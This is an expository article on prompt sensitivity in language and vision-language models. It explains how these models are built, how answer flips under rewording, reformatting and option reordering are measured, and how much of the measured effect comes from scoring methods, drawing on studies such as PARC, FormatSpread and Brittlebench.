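# Prompt sensitivity in language models and in the vision-language models built on them

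## What prompt sensitivity is and how a vision-language model is built

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a language model's answers when the prompt changes but its meaning and correct answer do not. A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and predicts the next piece of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. Most VLMs contain a language model, called the backbone. The prompt is everything the model receives in one request: the instruction, the question, the answer options, their layout and any images.

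Suppose a picture shows two animals side by side, and the one on the left has the longer fur. A user could put the question to a VLM in any of these ways:

1. Which animal has longer fur? (A) Left (B) Right
2. In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur? (A) Left (B) Right
3. Which animal has longer fur? (A) Right (B) Left

The first two wordings come from *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how VLMs respond to altered prompts; the third only reverses the options. A stable and correct model answers A, A and B, choosing the same animal each time. A model can also be perfectly stable but wrong, for example by picking the right-hand animal all three times.

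### From a prompt to an answer

Before a language model can process a prompt, software cuts the text into tokens, short chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, describes two steps: a pre-tokenizer splits the text by rule (so that no chunk mixes two scripts, for example), and a subword tokenizer then produces the final sequence. The model looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. It passes these vectors through many layers of calculation, in which each position draws on the positions before it, and ends with a score *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

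$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The model picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it produces a token that marks the end.

In a multiple-choice test the whole answer may be one token, "A" or "B". Dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

so the choice between them depends on whether a single difference is above or below zero. Replace a comma with a semicolon and the token sequence is different, the vectors that follow shift, and the difference moves with them. Usually it stays on the same side of zero. When it crosses, the answer flips. Nothing in the arithmetic marks two prompts as equivalent, and a network treats them alike only as far as its training happens to have produced that result.

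*Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested seven VLMs under 48 prompt formats and found that the effects of format persisted even where a model had high confidence in the correct answer. Flipped answers may therefore not be limited to cases where two options are nearly tied.

Chatbots also tend to pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. Rosenthal and colleagues removed this separate source of variation by turning random sampling off, so any difference between their runs came from the prompt.

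### Four kinds of change

Rewording is the most familiar kind. Schmalfuss and colleagues used another language model, LLaMA3-70B, to rewrite each question as an instruction ("State which animal has longer fur"), a shorter question ("Which fur is longer?") and a longer question. Rewording is also the least strictly defined kind, because somebody has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a paraphrase can easily change the meaning slightly.

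Changing a prompt's format does not change its wording. Rosenthal and colleagues divide a multiple-choice prompt into the question, the instruction, the options, the option labels, the mark between a label and its option, and the mark between one option and the next. They varied the last three, using four sets of labels (capitals, lowercase letters, numbers and Roman numerals), four marks after the label and three separators between options, for a total of 48 formats. For example, "a. Left; b. Right" means the same as "(A) Left, (B) Right". Test datasets have no standard layout, so the format used for a benchmark's reported scores is one arbitrary choice among many.

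Reordering the options keeps them all but moves the correct one to a new position and usually gives it a new label. This belongs in a separate category because a model may favour the first option, or the letter A, regardless of what the option says. The effects of order and format are easy to confuse in an experiment, so Rosenthal and colleagues repeated each question in every format with the options rotated through the available positions.

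The fourth kind of change alters the question's meaning. "Which animal has shorter fur?" looks much like the original question, but the correct answer is now the other animal, so a model that sticks to its earlier choice has misread the question. Such changes, made with a negation or an antonym, test comprehension. Only rewording, format and option order test prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the model's answer should stay the same under them.

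Several studies use one name for both changes that keep the correct answer and changes that alter it. Of the 11 changes in *PARC*, six keep the correct answer and five alter it. Some are changes to the picture: blurring, brightening or rotating it should leave the answer alone, while replacing the correct picture with another should not. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, average consistency with the original prompt across 22 VLMs was 0.63 to 0.78 for the three rewordings. For the three textual changes of meaning, where consistency means that the answer changed as it should, it was 0.09 to 0.35. Schmalfuss and colleagues combine both groups in each model's overall score, so a low score may reflect trouble with the word "not" more than brittleness. They also cite an earlier benchmark for text-only models that covers both kinds of change.

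The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. Schmalfuss and colleagues count swapping the two pictures as a change of meaning, because the correct answer goes from "Left" to "Right". But the question and the long-haired animal stay the same and only the animal's position changes, so the swap looks a lot like reordering the options.

### Image encoder, connector, backbone

The term "vision-language model" covers several designs, which *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sorts by training method. CLIP, a contrastive model, was trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. It can score how well an image matches a text, but it doesn't write answers, so results on CLIP don't carry over directly to models that do.

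Most models that answer questions about images have three parts. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an influential early example in which each part is fairly simple.

First, the image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a vector of visual features for each. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the patches start 14 pixels apart, so a picture 448 pixels square yields 32 × 32, or 1,024, patches.

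A connector then converts the features into vectors of the same length as those the backbone uses for text tokens. LLaVA does this with a single matrix of learned numbers:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here *Z* is the encoder's features, *W* the matrix and *H* the resulting token-like vectors. Qwen2.5-VL groups neighbouring patches in fours and passes each group through a small neural network, which reduces the 1,024 patches to 256 vectors. Other connectors are more elaborate. In BLIP-2, as Bordes and colleagues explain, a small network with a fixed number of learned "query" vectors extracts information from the image features and passes it to the language model.

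Finally the backbone processes the image vectors and the text together. The summary of Qwen2.5-VL in *A failure of Imagination* (2026) is that the patch vectors simply go into the language model's context like the embedding (the vector) of any other token. What follows is ordinary next-token prediction with an image added to the conditions:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{text}) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid \text{image}, \text{text}, y_{<i})$$

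The wording of the question therefore reaches the final scores by the same route as in a text-only model. A stray semicolon can still change the difference between the scores for "A" and "B", and so can the image vectors. The route is more complicated in some newer designs. For example, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes taking features from three levels of the encoder and adding them inside the first three layers of the backbone.

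Several VLMs can use the same language model as their backbone. Models from the Qwen3 family, for example, are used in Qwen3-VL, in *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), and in another developer's model, described in the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026). Researchers can therefore compare VLMs that start from the same language model but differ in encoder, connector and training.

### Which parts developers train

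Joining the parts takes further training, and developers differ over which parts they let it change. A "frozen" part keeps its old values.

| Model | Image encoder | Connector | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (2021) | trained from scratch | trained from scratch | frozen |
| MiniGPT-4 (2023) | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA (2023) | frozen | trained in both stages | trained in the second stage only |
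| Qwen3-VL (2025) | frozen in the first stage, then trained | trained throughout | frozen in the first stage, then trained |

Liu and colleagues first trained only LLaVA's matrix, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, and then trained the matrix and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses. The Qwen Team followed the same order for Qwen3-VL with far more data, training the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens and then all three parts on roughly 2.1 trillion. The second stage included text-only material to maintain the backbone's language ability. The team then fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, trained it to imitate stronger models and used reinforcement learning.

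*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that freezing a text-only backbone, rather than retraining it, seems to limit its grasp of images and other non-text inputs, whereas evidence on freezing the image encoder is mixed. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a typical two-stage training recipe in which both stages maximise the probability of the correct text. That objective has no term for giving the same answer to two wordings of a question, so any improvement in stability is a by-product of the training examples.

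Whether the language model backbone is frozen affects where prompt sensitivity could come from. MiniGPT-4's backbone is frozen, so when a prompt has no image, it performs the same calculation as the original language model and has the same weaknesses. A retrained backbone may have different ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* states that the largest model beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks, so the retrained backbone clearly behaves differently, but those benchmarks measure accuracy, not stability under rewording.

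### Models that learn from images and text together

Some developers mix images with text from the start of training instead of adding images to a finished language model. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, call this early fusion, as opposed to late fusion, where images are added only after a stage of text-only training. Bordes and colleagues describe Chameleon, which was trained on text, images and code together, with the images converted into discrete tokens like those of text. More recently, *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 as examples of models trained on images from the start of pretraining.

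Papers use the terms for fusion inconsistently. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines fusion by architecture and classifies Qwen3-VL as a "native" model of the "mid-fusion" type, although it started from a finished Qwen3. It puts Kimi K2.5 in the same group, while *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists that model under early fusion. The timing of fusion can vary independently of the architecture. For example, *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports training a model from scratch on images and text with a ready-made, frozen image encoder. Timing is what matters for prompt sensitivity, because it determines whether there was ever a finished language model to compare with. Late fusion is still the prevailing method according to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, which also notes a shift towards early fusion.

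Early fusion does not remove the text objective. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes native training in which the model reads images and text in one stream but only its predictions of text tokens count towards the error. Late fusion seems to affect how a model handles text. Liew and colleagues tested models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and found that, for a fixed amount of data, late-fusion models predicted captions better and plain text worse, and the disadvantage on text was about the same at every size. They measured prediction error and did not test reworded prompts.

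A VLM built on a prompt-sensitive language model could plausibly keep that sensitivity, lose it or become more sensitive. It might keep it because the same backbone still turns the words into an answer. Further training on trillions of tokens might remove it. Sensitivity might also increase, because images add more things that can vary and retraining could have introduced new sensitivities in the backbone. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that VLMs "inherit LLM prompt sensitivity", but all 22 models they compared were VLMs, and showing inheritance would require measuring the language models as well.

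## How sensitivity is measured, and how much of it the scoring creates

Researchers put a number on prompt sensitivity in several ways, and the same set of answers can look perfectly stable on one measure and very unstable on another. Suppose a researcher asks a model ten yes/no questions, each in two equivalent wordings, and marks the answers:

| Number of questions | First wording | Second wording |
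|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right |
| 1 | wrong | wrong |

The model gets seven questions right under each wording, but it changes its answer to four of them.

### The measures, worked through on ten questions

Spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst of several equivalent prompts. If $A_j$ is the accuracy under prompt *j*, then

$$\text{spread} = \max_j A_j - \min_j A_j$$

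In the example the spread is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, because the two questions the model loses under the second wording cancel the two it gains. Spread shows how far a benchmark score depends on the prompt, but it misses changes in individual answers that offset each other. It also depends on how many prompts the researcher tries, since an extra prompt can widen the spread but never narrow it. Some studies report the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts instead.

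To measure consistency, Schmalfuss and colleagues score each question 1 if the model's answers to two equivalent prompts match and 0 if they don't, whether or not the answers are right, and then average the scores. Here the answers match on six of the ten questions, so consistency is 0.6 and the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answers differ, is 40%.

Flip rate is easy to understand but coarse, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model has changed but its answer has not. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is much smaller and flips the answer. With access to the model's probabilities, a researcher can compare the two distributions, *P* and *Q*, directly. One measure that does this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

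$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It is about 0.02 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.85, and about 0.0003 for the fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

Neither consistency nor flip rate allows for luck. Two people guessing at random would agree on half of all yes/no questions, so a consistency of 0.6 is less impressive than it sounds. Chance correction rescales a score *s* by the score *c* that guessing would earn:

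$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - c}{1 - c} \quad \text{for } s \ge c$$

The example gives (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the model is a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect consistency. For scores below chance, Schmalfuss and colleagues divide by *c* instead of 1 − *c*, so the worst possible score is −1. The correction matters most when some of the prompts being compared are easier to answer by guessing than others. With three options, a guesser gets a third of ordinary questions right but two thirds of negated ones ("Which object is not red?"). On one of their datasets, VLMs scored higher on negated questions than on ordinary ones before the correction, and lower after it.

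The choice of chance level is partly arbitrary. Two unrelated sets of answers, each 70% right, would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of yes/no questions. With 0.58 as the chance level, the corrected consistency in the example drops from 0.2 to about 0.05, which means the answers to the two wordings agree only slightly more often than those of two unrelated models with the same accuracy would.

The last measure asks how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the prompt and how much from some questions being harder than others. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a test suite built on text-only benchmarks, write *Y* = 1 for a right answer and *Y* = 0 for a wrong one and split the variance in two:

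$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D])}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]}_{\text{within a question, across prompts}}$$

*D* stands for the question and *P* for the prompt. The prompt's share is the second term divided by the total. In the example, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The four questions whose answers changed each have one right and one wrong mark, which gives a variance of 0.25. The other six have zero variance, so the average variance within a question is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The prompt's share is therefore 0.10/0.21, or about 48%, even though the spread for the same answers is zero.

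This share also rises with the number of prompts. If a model's marks were random and no question were harder than another, the expected share would be 50% with two prompts and 93% with fifteen. The 48% in the example is therefore close to what chance would give. Romanou and colleagues found shares of roughly half for most of the open-weight models they tested, but they used about fifteen kinds of change. Those models were therefore far more stable than the one in the example.

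### Flips per pair and flips per question

A study with more than two wordings can count flips in two ways. It can compare each paraphrase with the original and report the share of pairs that disagree, or it can report the share of questions on which the model flipped at least once. Suppose 5% of answers flip under any one paraphrase. With four paraphrases and independent flips, the share of questions with at least one flip is

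$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$$

So "5% of answers change" and "19% of questions are unstable" can describe the same model. Real flips probably cluster on certain questions. If the same questions flipped every time, the share of unstable questions would stay at 5%, and if no question ever flipped twice, it would be 20%. A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts answers or questions and how many prompts were used.

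*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave more distinct answers per question as the number of paraphrases grew from none to five, and presents this as a sign that rewording confuses them. But a running count of distinct answers can never fall, so the rise alone is weak evidence of confusion. A better measure is how much faster the count rises with paraphrases than when the original question is asked repeatedly.

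Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, use a measure that depends less on the number of prompts. They ask a question in its original form and in *n* altered forms, count how often the commonest answer appears ($f_m$), and compute

$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}$$

If a model answers "yes" four times and "no" once, *s* is 0.2. If one answer in twenty differs from the rest, *s* is 0.05, but the "at least one flip" count treats both questions as equally unstable.

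### The noise floor

Answers can also change when the prompt stays the same. A chatbot that samples its tokens at random and answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" otherwise will give different answers in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs of runs. Asking the question once in each of two wordings would therefore produce a flip about 42% of the time, even if the wording had no effect. The flip rate under an identical prompt is the noise floor, and only a flip rate above it is evidence of prompt sensitivity.

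Most studies try to lower the floor by reducing the temperature, a number that divides the token scores before the softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes almost all of the probability. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding, and in theory it produces the same output every time for the same prompt, as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) notes. However, *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which repeated requests got different outputs even under greedy decoding, including from hosted services that users would expect to be deterministic.

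Lu and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling from the most probable tokens and measured higher sensitivity under sampling. They suggest that the competing answers have similar probabilities on the questions where sensitivity is high, which is also where sampled answers vary most. Greedy decoding also distorts the measurement, in a different way, because it turns a shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 into a complete change of answer.

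A better approach is to measure how much scores vary when the input stays the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) did this for vision-language reward models, which look at images of a robot attempting a task and score its progress against a written instruction. Each model was queried ten times on each of 300 pairs of an attempt and an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across these repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction, so run-to-run noise explains very little of the variation across paraphrases.

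Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once and so could not do the same. Their full formula has a third term for variation between runs (*R*) of the same prompt:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y \mid D]) + \mathbb{E}_D[\text{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])] + \mathbb{E}_{D,P}[\text{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)]$$

With a single run, the third term ends up inside the second. They accordingly describe their estimates of the prompt's contribution as upper bounds.

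The third term may be large. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that, when two models answer the same questions, the noise from generating different answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. In one comparison of two training runs on a coding benchmark, it was about six times as large. Wang's remedy is to average several answers per question. He also lists prompt formatting and answer extraction as sources of this noise, so an experiment on prompts has to hold the extraction method fixed and repeat each prompt several times to isolate the effect of the wording.

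Prompt sensitivity can also be mistaken for bias in experiments that change a detail of the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of a model's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence in each prompt flipped 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. When they used paraphrases as the baseline to re-examine an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The method can still detect a real effect, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

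### Reading the answer off the output

To count a flip, researchers must also decide what the model answered. They have often used one of two shortcuts: searching the written reply for an expected string or pattern, or ignoring the reply and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its first token. Either shortcut can record a changed answer when only the style of the reply has changed. For example, if a model is about to open with "Sure!", the letter with the highest first-token probability is only the most likely of four letters that the model was not going to write first.

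Lu and colleagues gave models prompts that contained the correct answer ("The answer is 0"), and two models from the Flan-T5 family still failed. The larger one tended to write its answers in words, where the researchers expected a number.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the published evidence for prompt sensitivity is an artefact of this kind. They tested seven models on six text-only benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels on the options and how they asked for a response. They used greedy decoding to limit random variation, and scored the results in two ways. The conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice tests and used pattern-based extraction for two of the benchmarks with written answers. For the second scoring, another language model (Gemini 2.0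 Flash) read the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under each template, using a rank correlation in which 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Human annotators then marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The table combines these results for four of the benchmarks.

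| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates (human check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations for the three multiple-choice benchmarks cover the four open-weight models, and those for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, cover all seven. MATH is a useful control because its conventional scorer already treats equivalent expressions as equal when they are written differently. With that scorer, the rankings were as stable as under the judge. This supports the view that crude scoring, rather than automatic scoring in general, caused the instability elsewhere.

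### First tokens and written answers

Two studies from 2024 examined the first-token shortcut more closely. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six chat models multiple-choice questions and checked whether the letter with the highest first-token probability matched the option the model chose in its written reply. Simple string matching identified the chosen option correctly only 55% of the time, so they trained a small language model to read the replies, and it was correct 99% of the time.

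On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the answer read from the first token differed from the answer in the written reply in 51.4% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 13.2% for the larger Llama 2 70B and about 9% for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% on its written replies and 34.9% on its first tokens. The first-token method can also create sensitivity to format. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B chose C on about 85% of opinion questions by the first-token method, while its written replies were spread much more evenly.

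Llama 2 7B declined to answer about half of the opinion questions, so part of the mismatch came from replies that chose no option. When the researchers shuffled the options, the written replies of five of the six models were more consistent than their first tokens. Refusals may account for some of this advantage, because a model that refuses every time is also consistent.

A follow-up with the same lead author, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, tested four chat models on MMLU with typos, swapped letters, swapped words and reordered options. The measure was the entropy of each model's answers to a question over repeated runs,

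$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave answer *i*. Identical answers score 0, and an even split over four options scores 2. For scale, a model that gives one answer seven times out of eight and another answer once has an entropy of 0.54.

| Model | Swapped words: first token | Swapped words: written | Reordered options: first token | Reordered options: written |
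|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Scoring the written answer instead of the first token lowers the entropy by about a third to nearly a half for the first three models, but not at all for Mistral 7B. Mistral usually begins its reply with the option letter, as instructed, so its first-token and written answers rarely differ. All of these models are small and old by current standards. If newer models follow such instructions at least as well as Mistral 7B, first-token scoring should misrepresent their answers less often and create less of the measured sensitivity.

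### How far the objection goes

The objection is strongest against studies that rank chat models by first-token probabilities or use strict pattern matching. The huge range for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge is clearly one of the results it applies to most. First-token scores are easier to defend for models without chat training, which may not follow an instruction to name an option, and for studies of a model's internal preferences rather than its replies.

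It also affects part of *Brittlebench*, although Romanou and colleagues let the models write freely before answering. Their scorer reads only the option a model places inside a special answer tag. When they added worked examples to the prompt and put quotation marks at both ends of the text, the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would score more than 20%. A model that merely failed to follow the question should score about as well as guessing, so many of the replies probably had no readable answer in the tag. That is a real failure for a program that relies on the tag, but it isn't the same as the model choosing a different answer.

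A judge is an imperfect remedy too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how rewording a judge's instructions affects its verdicts. It analysed 50 judge prompts for six features, including length, choice of verb and the role given to the judge. None of the features predicted agreement between judge models better than a random grouping of the prompts did, so there is no obvious recipe for a stable judge prompt. However, comparing a reply with a known correct answer is easier than most judging, and changing the judge to GPT-4o-mini barely altered Hua and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

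The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* is also the best evidence that some of the sensitivity is real. People read the answers, and for 27% of questions across all six benchmarks, at least one of the 12 templates changed the mark from right to wrong or the reverse. This count leaves out switches from one wrong answer to another. Hua and colleagues take the other 73%, which got the same mark under every template, as confirmation that templates hardly matter. The 27% is a rate per question over 12 prompts, and the rate per pair could be as low as about 3%.

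Small standard deviations are consistent with this. If a new template changed the marks on 100 questions out of 1,000, in random directions, accuracy would typically move by only about one percentage point. The MATH results show this pattern, with near-perfect agreement on the ranking of models but different marks on about a third of the questions. Hua and colleagues have good evidence that average scores and rankings are steadier than earlier work implied, but much weaker evidence that individual answers are steady, which is what matters to a person asking a single question.

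Their templates were also limited to changes in the instruction and the answer format. They left the content of each question alone, and the listed changes did not include option order. In *Look at the Text*, reordering the options disturbed written answers more than any other change did. The robot reward models return a score, so a scorer has no wording to misread, yet their scores still varied far more between paraphrases than between repeated calls.

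VLMs that answer in free text are harder to score. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) note in *MM-R3* that an exact-match rule would reject "man" where the reference answer is "person". To measure consistency, they therefore use a separate model to rate how similar two replies are in meaning, and count the pair as consistent if the rating exceeds 0.7. Their paraphrases are another source of error. People judged 93% of a sample of 300 to be equivalent to the original, so even a perfect model might have had reason to change its answer on some of the rest. Neither problem explains the clearest inconsistencies. Asked the same question about a horse's hooves in three wordings, BLIP-2 gave three different purposes: protecting the hooves from splinters, protecting the horse's legs, and making the hooves more visible.

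## Rewording and reformatting in text-only models

An early study found that language models were, in a sense, not sensitive enough to the meaning of their instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2022) gave models a few training examples of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Across more than 30 hand-written prompts, the models often learned as quickly from irrelevant or deliberately misleading instructions as from good ones. Later work concentrated on how strongly models react to the way an instruction looks, which they can do even while ignoring what it means.

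Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect of format alone. Their tool, FormatSpread, builds formats from a fixed set of rules. A format consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the capitals in a descriptor, the separators, the spaces or line breaks between fields, and the style of numbering in a list. They don't change the wording, and they exclude layouts that nobody would plausibly write, so it is hard to argue that the meaning changed.

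### How FormatSpread searches

On a task with 1,000 questions, testing 320 formats in full would take 320,000 answers. FormatSpread reduces the cost by treating the formats like slot machines with unknown odds, a standard problem known as the multi-armed bandit. For each format *i* it keeps count of the questions tried, $N_i$, and the questions answered correctly, $S_i$. It then repeats three steps:

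1. Draw a plausible accuracy for every format from a Beta distribution, $\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\ \beta_i + N_i - S_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express a starting guess.
2. Test the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions.
3. Add the results to that format's counts.

A format with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is tested again, while a format with many wrong answers rarely does. After half the budget is used, the search picks the format with the lowest draw instead, to find the worst one. With a budget of 51,200 answers, this method estimated the spread to within one percentage point, compared with an error of four points when the same budget was divided evenly among the formats.

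### What formatting did to older models

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt contained one or more worked examples, which stayed the same while the format changed. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. A search over 320 formats gave a median spread of 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with maximums of 87.6 and 56.2. The spread stayed large in bigger models, with more worked examples, and after instruction tuning (further training on instructions paired with good responses).

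Some of the largest effects came from a single edit:

| Edit to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Label two sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Write the descriptors in lowercase instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The first row comes from a task with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that always chose the same answer could score 4.3% if that answer was rarely correct. The colons may therefore have made the model favour one answer regardless of the passage, rather than misread the passage.

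These examples are hand-picked, and most single edits had much smaller effects. About 11% of single edits changed accuracy by at least five points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, and 24% did when they required the output to begin with the exact expected text. That difference fits Hua and colleagues' objection that strict scoring inflates prompt sensitivity. The LLaMA-2 results also rely on comparing probabilities, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise.

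There was no obvious way to predict a good format. The researchers took random chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did about a third of the time, about as often as it would if the three scores were in random order. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time.

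Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) made the same case about wording in *State of What Art?*. They paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million results from 20 models. The models' scores and rankings changed with the paraphrase, so a ranking based on one instruction per task partly reflected the choice of instruction. They recommended evaluating models with several prompts per task.

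### Brittlebench: fifteen changes, eight models

Romanou and colleagues tested whether newer models still have the problem. *Brittlebench* applies 15 changes, in four groups, to existing test questions:

- Word-level changes add typos, delete common words such as "of", put spaces around punctuation, insert runs of extra spaces, merge words or split them.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
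- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase to the prompt.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to replace words, rearrange the sentence or rewrite it freely.

The models were Claude Opus 4.5, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, three Qwen3 models and three Llama models. The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and the graduate-level science test GPQA. Each loss in the table is the drop in average accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change in the group. The prompts for these results contained no worked examples.

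| Model | Accuracy on original prompts | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
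| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Seven of the eight models lost no more than about a point on average from rewording, and two Llama models scored higher on the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may handle ordinary rewording well, or that GPT-4o may turn questions into standard prose that is easy for other language models to process. If the second explanation is right, human paraphrases would lower scores more.

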